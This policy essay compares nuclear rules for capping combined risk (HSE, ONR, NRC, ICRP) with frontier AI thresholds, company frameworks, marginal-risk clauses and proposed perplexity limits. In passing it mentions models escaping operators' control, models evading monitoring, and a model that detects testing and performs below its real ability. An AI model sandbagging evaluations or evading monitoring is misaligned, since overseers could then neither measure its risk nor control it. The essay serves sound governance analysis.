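HSE nevertheless dropped the programme-wide cap in 1992 and replaced it with a limit on the risk of a major accident at any one plant. It still thought there was clearly some maximum number of reactors that people could tolerate, but found it difficult or impossible to set that number from risk estimates alone. Nobody knew how safe future designs would be. The government would decide on new stations one at a time, and competing companies might propose them. Each decision would have to weigh a very broad estimate of the combined risk against the benefits of nuclear power.

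A government would face all of these practical difficulties with AI, but they do not show that the total risk is unimportant. Each new station adds only a little risk, so case-by-case decisions that each look reasonable could add up to a total that nobody would have approved at the start.

The risk estimates were also unstable. In 1988 HSE thought that 20 modern reactors were about a tenth as likely as Canvey Island to cause an accident of comparable size. In 1992, after taking more account of human error, it thought that 20 to 50 reactors were about as likely as Canvey to kill some hundreds of people. If Canvey's figure is 1 in 5,000 in both cases, the first estimate puts 20 reactors at a fifth of the 1988 cap, and the second puts 20 to 50 reactors at twice the cap. A fixed cap could therefore permit a whole programme one year and forbid it a few years later, although the reactors had not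 changed. HSE did not mention this as a reason for dropping the cap.

The 1988 cap also left out some of the reactor risk the public faced. It covered only future reactors of modern design, not the 35 or so older ones already running in Britain or the French reactors, some of which could affect southern England in an accident. HSE described the risk from the older and foreign plants as one that "exists and is accepted". A national cap on AI risk would have the same gap, since it would not bind developers abroad.

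### Bounds for a reactor, a site and a society

HSE did use two tiers within a single reactor. Its assessors aimed for no more than a 1 in 1,000,000 chance per year of an accident that could give the most exposed person 1,000 mSv or more. As a working rule, no single sequence of faults should have more than a 1 in 10,000,000 chance of causing such an accident. Ten sequences at that level would use up the allowance, so the assessors still had to add up the sequences. This resembles a dose limit with constraints beneath it, and it works because one operator controls the whole reactor and one analysis covers it.

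In *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's present nuclear regulator, sets targets for one person's total risk of death from accidents at all the facilities on a site. Splitting a facility therefore does not enlarge the allowance.

In July 2026 the regulator published a draft replacement, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), which sets two levels for each kind of risk. A risk above the upper level is unacceptable. Inspectors should stop asking for improvements once a risk is below the lower level.

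| Yearly probability | Upper level | Lower level |
|---|---|---|
| One person's death from an accident | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Accidents at one site that kill 100 or more people, at once or eventually | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |

The second row limits what British regulators call societal risk, the risk of a disaster large enough to affect the country as a whole. The limit applies to each site separately, so it does not cap the total risk. If ten sites were all at the upper level, the yearly probability of such an accident somewhere in Britain would be about 1 in 10,000, which equals HSE's 1988 cap, and with twenty sites it would be about twice the cap.

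Accident risks and normal doses can also add up to more than a total limit. The draft keeps 1 in 10,000 a year as the boundary of tolerable risk for a member of the public, and applies it to risks of every kind. A neighbour at the upper level for accidents is already at that boundary. If the same neighbour also received the legal maximum of 1 mSv a year from normal running, the combined risk would be 1.5 in 10,000 a year. Few if any real neighbours are near either figure, but the bounds alone do not prevent a combined risk above the boundary.

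Unlike the dose limit, these levels have no legal force. A site above the upper level may keep running if its operator can show that no reasonably practicable measure would reduce the risk in the short term, and inspectors should then look for a longer-term plan. The draft also warns against relying on yearly averages. An operator might argue that a dangerous repair is acceptable because it will last only a month, then extend it repeatedly. ONR tells inspectors not to accept a short duration as the only justification.

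The levels may soon change. According to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), the final version of the principles was due in December 2026. ONR also plans to update the risk framework after a government expert panel reports on how much nuclear risk is tolerable, according to its consultation document (ONR, 2026).

American safety goals also apply to each plant separately. Under the NRC's policy, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risks of accidental death and of fatal cancer. If the existing risk of fatal cancer is about 1 in 300 a year, the average HSE gave for Britain, a plant may add about 1 in 300,000 a year. Ten plants affecting the same people could together add 1% to each existing risk.

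### Several failures at once

Analysts often reach very low accident probabilities by multiplying the probabilities of separate failures. HSE gives a simplified example in which a reactor's main water pumps fail once in 100 years, and the shutdown system fails once in every 100,000 times it is needed. The chance that both fail is then 1 in 10,000,000 a year. The multiplication is valid only if nothing that stops the pumps also makes the shutdown system less reliable. Two backup pumps give much less protection than they seem to if both depend on the same electricity supply.

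The same problem can affect whole reactors. In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the power for cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. An analysis that treated each reactor as a separate source would have missed that one event could disable several at once, which was much of what made the accident so serious.

Suppose a site has four reactors, and an accident at any one of them would kill 60 people. An analyst who considers each reactor alone will find no accident that kills 100 or more. If a flood could disable all four, it would kill 240, and the site's societal risk would depend almost entirely on the probability of that flood. Applying the bound to the whole site means that somebody has to look for such a flood. (AI developers that use similar methods could likewise fail together.)

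### An event that kills everyone

Risk constraints and HSE's individual limits both apply to the person at greatest risk. For a nuclear plant this is a cautious choice, because only a few people live near enough to face a risk close to the maximum. HSE expected most people near a modern station to face a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000,000, and the average person elsewhere in the country to face a much lower one.

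This reasoning fails if one event could kill everyone. Suppose a technology has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing human extinction. Each person's yearly risk of death from it is 1 in 100,000, so the technology just meets the ICRP's constraint for the public. But the whole world population of about 8.3 billion bears this maximum risk, instead of a few neighbours, so the expected number of deaths is 83,000 a year.

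A pollutant that killed 83,000 people every year, at random across the world, would pose the same risk to each person as this extinction risk and cause the same expected number of deaths. But humanity would survive the pollutant's certain yearly deaths, whereas the extinction risk would cause no deaths in almost every year but carry about a 1 in 1,000 chance per century of killing everyone. A bound on individual risk treats these two cases as equal.

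HSE said that individual risk is not an adequate measure of total risk, because the number of people exposed also matters. It noted that people take one event with many deaths more seriously than the same number of separate deaths, partly because a large accident disrupts society and raises questions about who was responsible. These reasons apply only if there are survivors. With extinction, it matters more that nobody could recover or learn from the mistake, and that there would be no future generations.

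If only the deaths of people now alive count, the two hazards are equally bad, but 83,000 expected deaths a year would still be a very strong reason to act. The NRC's price for radiation dose implies a value of roughly $10 million for each death avoided, so removing the risk would be worth up to $830 billion a year. This applies an American value to the whole world, but a much lower value would still justify enormous spending.

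The British bound on societal risk puts all accidents that kill 100 or more people into one class, so it allows an event that killed everyone the same yearly probability as one that killed 100. This is defensible for reactors because HSE found that accidents killing 100 people and accidents killing 1,000 were about equally likely, while much larger ones were substantially less likely. Nobody has a comparable reason to assume that the worst AI accidents are much less likely than moderately bad ones.

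A regulator could instead require the probability to fall as the number of deaths rises, as some American guidelines for dams do. One simple rule would hold the expected number of deaths constant:

highest yearly probability = expected deaths allowed per year / deaths in the event

An accident that would kill 100 people and has a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 causes 0.001 expected deaths a year. For the same number of expected deaths, an event that would kill 8.3 billion people could have a yearly probability of at most about 1 in 8 trillion. The rule is consistent, but no developer could show that it had met such a low limit.

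### Causes that nobody foresaw

Even the much larger probabilities in nuclear safety are hard to establish. The ICRP warns that probability assessment is limited by how well people can forecast unlikely events. Where many different events could start an accident, it advises caution about any estimate of the overall probability, because analysts may have missed some of those events. It suggests that decision-makers can often learn more by considering the probability and the dose separately than by multiplying them.

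A small chance that analysts have overlooked a fault can add more risk than all the faults they counted. Suppose they calculate that a plant has a 1 in 10,000,000 chance of a major accident each year, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have missed a fault that causes such an accident once in 1,000 years. The possibility of a missed fault adds 1 in 1,000,000 to the yearly probability, ten times the calculated figure. Analysing the known faults more precisely would hardly change the total.

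In 1988 HSE calculated that the chance of an uncontrolled release from a reactor was about 1 in 1,000,000 a year, but after allowing for factors it could not quantify, it put the true figure somewhere between that and 1 in 100,000. By 1992 it thought better methods had captured many of those factors. It still warned against taking a figure like 1 in 1,000,000 literally, because nobody could be completely certain that the analysts had considered everything.

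Human behaviour was especially hard to predict. In the serious 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American plant, operators misread their instruments and switched off the emergency cooling. At Chernobyl, staff disabled one safety system after another to run a test. Analysts can estimate how often people make simple slips, but HSE had too few examples of this kind of misunderstanding to predict how often it would happen at a particular plant. Malicious acts are even harder to predict, and the ICRP says they call for a specific approach. Much of the risk from AI involves deliberate misuse, for which a yearly probability would be least reliable.

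HSE was also cautious about software, because engineers could not test a complex program on every possible input, and different teams writing programs for the same task sometimes made the same mistakes. In 1992, HSE accepted no claim that a safety-critical computer system would fail less often than about once in every 10,000 times it was needed. Reactor designers could still reach a lower overall probability of failure by adding a simpler backup system that did not rely on software. An AI developer who wanted to claim a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of catastrophe would need a comparable safeguard that did not depend on the model behaving as intended.

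## Which AI risk thresholds exist and whom they bind

Since 2023, AI companies and governments have adopted many thresholds for dangerous AI. Most apply to one model at a time, and a few duties cover all of a developer's models together. These are rules for individual sources of risk. No company or government appears to have adopted a counterpart to the dose limit, which would cap the combined risk from all developers.

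### The 2024 case for risk thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, sort thresholds by what they measure.

- A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as posing systemic risk. Computation is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, so they would use it only to pick out models for closer study.
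- A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon.
- A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm directly.

In 2024 companies were setting capability thresholds without stating what probability of harm they would accept. Koessler and colleagues argued that risk thresholds would be more principled. They could align company decisions more closely with what society cares about, and a company that set its threshold in advance would find it harder to rationalize an inconvenient result. But Koessler and colleagues also considered estimates of AI risk highly unreliable and noted that a company bound by a risk threshold has a reason to produce low estimates. They therefore advised companies to use risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds.

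Suppose a company will accept at most a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that its model contributes to a biological attack with mass casualties. It estimates that a model able to guide a novice through every laboratory step would create a 1 in 20,000 chance, or 1 in 200,000 if filters blocked most dangerous requests. The company therefore makes that ability its capability threshold and requires the filters on any model that reaches it. A government that capped total risk could use the same method, with each developer starting from its share of the cap.

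The precedents cited from other industries mostly limit the risk from a single unit. British nuclear regulators judge risk per plant. American aviation rules require that a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing have a probability of at most 1 in a billion per flight-hour. If airlines flew 50 million hours a year, that would permit one such failure every 20 years on average, and if they flew twice as much, one every 10 years. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies likewise promised to set thresholds for severe risks "posed by a model or system".

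### The companies' frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can use laboratory equipment to complete the whole engineering process without human help. OpenAI will not deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it requires safeguards for a Critical model during development too.

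These thresholds have affected real decisions. In August 2026 OpenAI paused work on a model called Astra because it might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was at that level and needed stronger safeguards. It was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. Meanwhile, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had decided the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by early December.

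Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) also identifies capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the update an improvement overall but found that it still relied on the company's internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective 8 July) comes closest to treating the whole developer as one source. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report covering all the models it has released, plus any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The report must assess the overall risk as well as each type of threat. The policy sets no numerical limit on overall risk. Anthropic explains whether it believes the benefits justify the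 risks, and its chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether to go ahead. This process is closer to the ICRP's principle of justification than to a dose constraint.

The companies also mean different things by a catastrophe. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic means existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons refers to events at least as bad as COVID-19. Even if each company published a yearly probability of catastrophe, a regulator could not add the figures up, because they would be probabilities of different events.

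### What the laws require

The main laws largely let developers choose their own thresholds. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act puts similar duties on large developers. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, also calls for a framework that covers how the company decides whether a model's risk is acceptable.

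OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 in response to both the Californian law and the EU code. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The threshold for severity is much higher in the *Preparedness Framework*, at thousands of deaths, so OpenAI now uses two definitions. The newer framework describes three tiers of increasing capability for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. Its approach to harmful manipulation is still exploratory. Before deploying a model, OpenAI decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, given the model's tier and safeguards.

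The laws have made some of the companies' voluntary practices compulsory, and they seem to have kept the companies' approach of addressing risk separately for each developer. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Two developers can comply while accepting quite different levels of risk, and the limits on existing developers do not tighten when a new one arrives.

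| Rule | What it applies to | Who chooses the level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Each model or deployment | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* | Each model | Google DeepMind |
| Anthropic's capability thresholds | Each model | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | All its released models and some internal ones | No numerical level |
| SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code | Each covered developer and its models | Largely the developer |

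### What companies say about the total

Anthropic describes AI risk as a collective action problem, because the overall risk depends on several developers and no single one can keep it low. Its first policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic gave up that approach in February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

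Anthropic argues that a careful developer who paused might make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for. The argument depends on the careful developer reducing the risk from other companies by more than its own models add. That may be true of some developer, but every developer has a motive to believe it of itself, and outsiders would find it hard to check.

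Even the industry-wide recommendations do not cap the total risk. They are meant to keep catastrophic risk "reliably low" across the industry, but each one asks "a frontier developer" to make a strong argument about its own systems. For example, a developer should show that its models do not make attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. If twenty developers each made such a catastrophe slightly more likely, all twenty might pass, and nobody would have to show that the combined increase was small.

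Google DeepMind made a similar point to Anthropic's in the February 2025 version of its framework, saying that some of its measures would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection.

OpenAI has proposed limits that every leading company would share. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported on 23 November that Jakub Pachocki had suggested perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. A week later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the plan would require labs to have safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

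Such a limit would bind every participating developer, which no company's own framework can do. But it would cap each model's capability, not the combined risk. If three companies built models up to the limit and seven more then did the same, the combined risk would probably grow, but the limit would not change. The proposal is like setting one dose constraint for all power stations without a dose limit on the total from all of them.

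### Marginal-risk clauses

Marginal risk is the risk a developer adds to what would exist without it. A marginal-risk clause lets a developer consider other companies' behaviour when deciding how much protection its own models need.

OpenAI has such a clause for cases where another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, provided the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI announces it publicly, and its safeguards stay more protective than the other company's. Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI might release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk".

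A marginal-risk clause can give one developer a reason to be less careful when another is reckless. A shared cap would have the opposite effect. Suppose a government allows two developers a combined 10 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe per year. If one already accounts for 8 in 100,000, the other has only 2 in 100,000 left and must be more careful than before.

OpenAI's justification is that a rival's unprotected model raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. This argument is good when the risk comes from deliberate misuse. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, and one blocks 99% of requests for help with biological weapons while the other blocks half. Anyone the first company turns away can go to the second. If the first company blocked only 90%, the chance of an attack would hardly change, and legitimate biologists might get fewer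 refusals.

The argument is much weaker for a model that might escape its operators' control. One company's poor monitoring does not make another company's model less likely to escape, or less harmful if it does, so poor monitoring at either company adds to the total risk. OpenAI's first condition ought to rule out relaxing safeguards in such a case, but OpenAI itself would judge whether the increase in risk was meaningful.

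How much risk that word allows depends on how a developer measures the increase. An added risk of 1 in 100,000 doubles a baseline of 1 in 100,000, but increases a baseline of 1 in 1,000 by only 1%. A developer that judged the increase as a percentage could therefore add more risk when the existing risk was higher. Several developers could also use the same clause. If five careful companies each relaxed their standards to just above those of the most careless developer, each change might look negligible beside the existing risk, though the five together might not be. Doses from exempt radiation sources can also add up, but regulators chose a very low exemption level to allow for this.

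Anthropic treats marginal risk differently, in that its policy allows it to argue that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. If it relies partly on this argument when the industry's absolute risk is high, it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument is a major factor in the decision, the board and an independent trust must also approve the Risk Report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total. The public would then learn that the total was high, but nobody would be obliged to reduce it.

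Anthropic has also made commitments that depend on its competitors. If it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protection, again delaying if necessary. Neither commitment applies when Anthropic has no clear lead and some competitor is careless, which is when total risk may be highest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but does not promise to.

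Anthropic recommends that developers of the most dangerous models protect them against theft by the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime. This part of its recommendations does become stricter as others become less careful, because developers need better security when the actors outside the regime are more capable.

Radiation operators cannot loosen their protection because a neighbour discharges more. Under American guidance, all sources should be assessed once a site could use a quarter of the public limit, so the neighbour's discharges leave the operator less room. But a regulator can restrain both plants, whereas an AI developer has no power over its rivals. Caution also puts developers at a disadvantage. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computation it needs. A less careful competitor could use that computation to build a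 better model. Marginal-risk clauses are an understandable response to the lack of a regulator that binds everyone. Anthropic thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers.

### Who should set the thresholds

Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds, because the thresholds determine how much danger society accepts. For the later *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts from government, business, universities and civil society, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. The participants, however, generally agreed that several groups should set thresholds together and that neither companies nor governments should do so alone.

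The participants worried about conflicts of interest and thought companies might underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold. They wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce, and most thought a company should disclose publicly when it exceeded one. They did not agree on how to justify a particular threshold or what else a company should do after exceeding it. Some doubted that thresholds were appropriate. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have encouraged support for thresholds, because they never asked participants directly whether thresholds are appropriate.

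The survey gives little guidance on a total cap, because none of the 98 statements participants rated was about a limit on the combined risk from several developers. Participants did agree that not every threshold needs to be based on a model. Their answers predate OpenAI's current marginal-risk clause and Anthropic's decision to stop making unconditional commitments.

Under today's AI frameworks, the same company usually writes the threshold, tests its model and decides whether the result is acceptable. Radiation protection divides such decisions among the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), national authorities and operators.

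### What AI governance has borrowed from nuclear regulation

AI governance has already taken several ideas from nuclear safety. Koessler and colleagues cite the British thresholds for unacceptable and "broadly acceptable" risk, and Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts about thresholds at and between those two levels. The advice to derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds also has a precedent, since American regulators use risk thresholds to work out what safety measures a nuclear plant needs.

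Another borrowed idea is the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough. Nuclear operators in Britain have to produce one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to prepare structured safety documentation before they continue a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and admits that making one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

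None of these frameworks, laws or studies combines a cap on total risk with a smaller share for each source. One reason may be that they draw more on the rules for nuclear accidents, which generally don't limit the combined risk, than on those for everyday radiation doses.

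## Measuring how much risk one AI developer adds

To check whether several AI developers together stay under a risk cap, a regulator needs a risk estimate for each developer and a way to combine the estimates. Radiation regulators use effective dose, which has three useful properties.

- Analysts can calculate it for one source. They can work out a power station's dose to a neighbour from its own discharges, without any data from other plants.
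- Doses from different sources add up. Someone who receives 0.2 mSv from one plant and 0.3 mSv from another has received 0.5 mSv.
- The total corresponds to an amount of harm, at roughly a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert.

Nobody appears to have proposed these properties as requirements for an AI unit, but a cap on combined risk would need all three. A regulator would need to calculate each developer's figure to check compliance, and to add the figures to get a total. The total would also have to be linked to harm, or there would be no reason to set the cap at one level rather than another.

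### Expected harm

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to translate the companies' differing capability thresholds into a single quantity, the harm that a model can be expected to add each year. They list the ways in which people could misuse a model, which they call pathways. For each pathway,

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

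They calculate this once for a world without AI assistance and once with it, take the difference, and sum the differences over all pathways.

Suppose criminals make 10,000 ransomware attempts a year, 5% of them succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000, for a yearly harm of $100 million. If a new model raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 8%, the harm rises to $240 million, so the model adds $140 million. This figure is then multiplied by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, less for access restricted to vetted customers, and possibly more than 1 for a model that anyone can download and modify. If vetting cut criminal use to a tenth, the model would add $14 million.

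Anterola and colleagues applied the method to cyberattacks aided by a model about as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts. No model from before 2026 had completed it. Anterola and colleagues calculated that public access to such a model would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. They compared this with $1 billion, a figure borrowed from California's SB 53. To keep the added harm below that figure, a developer's safeguards would have to reduce criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them.

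These figures are illustrative, and Anterola and colleagues say they chose the inputs themselves. They began with an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, then divided it among ten pathways so that the parts matched the total. They cite no source for the multipliers for different kinds of release. The outside estimate has a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the result scales with it, so this uncertainty alone could put the added harm anywhere from about $14 billion to $136 billion. The calculation also leaves out the benefit of AI that helps defenders. If defensive AI cancelled out all the added harm from simple crimes such as phishing, about $18 billion would remain. Anterola and colleagues therefore make a strong claim only about public access, for which the added harm exceeds $1 billion across the whole interval.

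A regulator would also have to standardize the test conditions, including how much computation a model can use. Models do better at the simulated attack with more computation, with gains of up to 59% from a tenfold increase and no sign of levelling off. Two developers who used different amounts could therefore report different success rates for equally capable models.

In principle, expected harm meets all three requirements, since analysts can calculate it for one developer and dollars of damage can be added. But the sum may count some losses twice. Criminals often use stolen passwords to launch ransomware, for example, and the calculation treats the two pathways as separate. (Two developers' figures can overlap as well, if the same criminal could use either model.)

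Expected harm also adds catastrophes and everyday crime into one figure. About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, fraudulent business emails and common malware, mostly in small incidents. A model with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing $68 trillion of damage would have almost the same expected harm. For a cap on catastrophic risk, analysts would have to separately estimate the probability of very large events, which have the least data.

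### Why biological risk has no number

Anterola and colleagues applied the same formula to biological weapons but declined to produce a figure. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that analysts cannot observe any of the formula's three terms. The yearly number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has seen the whole sequence succeed in modern times, and the casualties are hypothetical. Experts can estimate the terms, but unlike analysts of cybercrime, they have no records of real attacks to check their estimates against.

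The probability of success is itself a product of the attacker's chances of getting through each stage, from planning to releasing the agent. If AI raises the chance of success at the planning stage from 50% to nearly 100%, it can at most double the chance that the whole attack succeeds. The later stages depend more on materials and laboratory skill, and so far they have limited how much AI can help, but AI tools for biological design and laboratory automation are weakening these barriers. An attacker may also have several ways through a stage. Three independent ways of obtaining an agent, each with a 10% chance of success, together give a 27% chance, so an analyst who considers only one will underestimate the risk.

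Trials with people have not settled how much risk a model adds. In 2024, RAND, a research organisation, found no statistically significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without the language models of the time. In Anthropic's trials, Claude Opus 4 raised participants' scores for laboratory protocols by a factor of 1.82. Claude Opus 4.5 raised them by a factor of 1.97, just under the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Its successor, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small, the results came without confidence intervals, and a model that detects it is being tested may perform below its real ability.

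Anterola and colleagues do not try to model the harm from AI that automates AI research, because nothing like it has happened before. Instead, they propose a threshold on speed, which a model would cross by making AI progress at least five times faster than its trend for at least three months. Of the three kinds of risk they studied, they give a figure for harm only for cyberattacks, the one kind where most of the expected damage falls well short of catastrophe.

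### A risk budget inside one developer

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), Campos, Papadatos and colleagues suggest that a developer treat its risk tolerance as a budget. The developer could allocate a large part of it to better coding ability, which brings a risk of cyberattacks, and less to other capabilities. Experts would then work out which test scores and safeguards keep each risk within its part of the budget.

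They illustrate this with a fictional rule. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the developer must reach a specified level of security to keep the yearly risk of a $500 million loss below 1%. The rule connects the tolerated risk, the model's capability and the strength of the safeguards, so fixing any two determines the third. A regulator could then check a test score and a security standard instead of estimating the probability of a disaster each time.

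The evidence connecting 60% on Cybench with 1% a year is missing. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that such links are hard to establish with current methods. Cybench has also become less useful as an indicator. By July 2026 the best models scored about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues rejected it for their own purposes because it could no longer distinguish strong models from stronger ones. A regulator would have to replace each test once models scored near its maximum, and re-estimate the link to harm each time.

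Dividing a budget also assumes that the parts add up to the whole. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) splits the risk of a single AI system among its data, its hardware, and its models and algorithms, and gives each part an allowance. The paper calls this an operational split. The parts may interact, and the method assigns the effects of any interaction to one part or another by convention. This is acceptable inside one company, where the same managers are responsible for every part. Two rival companies would have more reason to dispute which of them is responsible for an interaction.

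Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems, and think regulators should ideally set it. But they describe individual developers taking on risk up to that total, so the budget would still need to be divided among companies.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Testing what a model can do is easier than estimating the harm it might cause. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards.

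A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, in a very large body of text. To measure perplexity, researchers give the model text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. Then

log-perplexity = average of −log(probability assigned to the actual next token)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 in 4 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists log-perplexities for OpenAI models, including about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

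Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most important is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code and solve problems. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, for example, had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on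 Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through the more capable o3.

Kaplan also objected that developers could make their loss look worse without making the model weaker. He added that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. Alongside loss, he would track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

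Other evidence supports the objection about reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's perplexity figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was released almost three years later and was far more capable. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 downloadable models released between January 2025 and July 2026, measuring their capability with Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models overall. If the leading companies' models behaved the same way, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would apply exactly to those companies,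 since under a limit they would put more effort into everything it didn't cover.

Comparing companies is easier. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, the heights of the two companies' curves can't be compared directly, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test texts. Ivanov did something similar on a small scale, corrected for the different ways models divide text into tokens, and got much the same result from web pages, code and other material. Deliberate manipulation would be harder to deal with. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but might still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit, because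 it would slow development somewhat and the companies could improve the limit later.

Even if regulators could measure perplexity perfectly, they could not use it to calculate how much of a total cap each developer had used, because it is not a unit of risk. Two models that each have a log-perplexity of 0.8 do not together pose a risk of 1.6. Lower values mean more capable models, so the sum would fall as the models became more capable, when it should rise. Nobody knows what probability of catastrophe corresponds to 0.8. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level.

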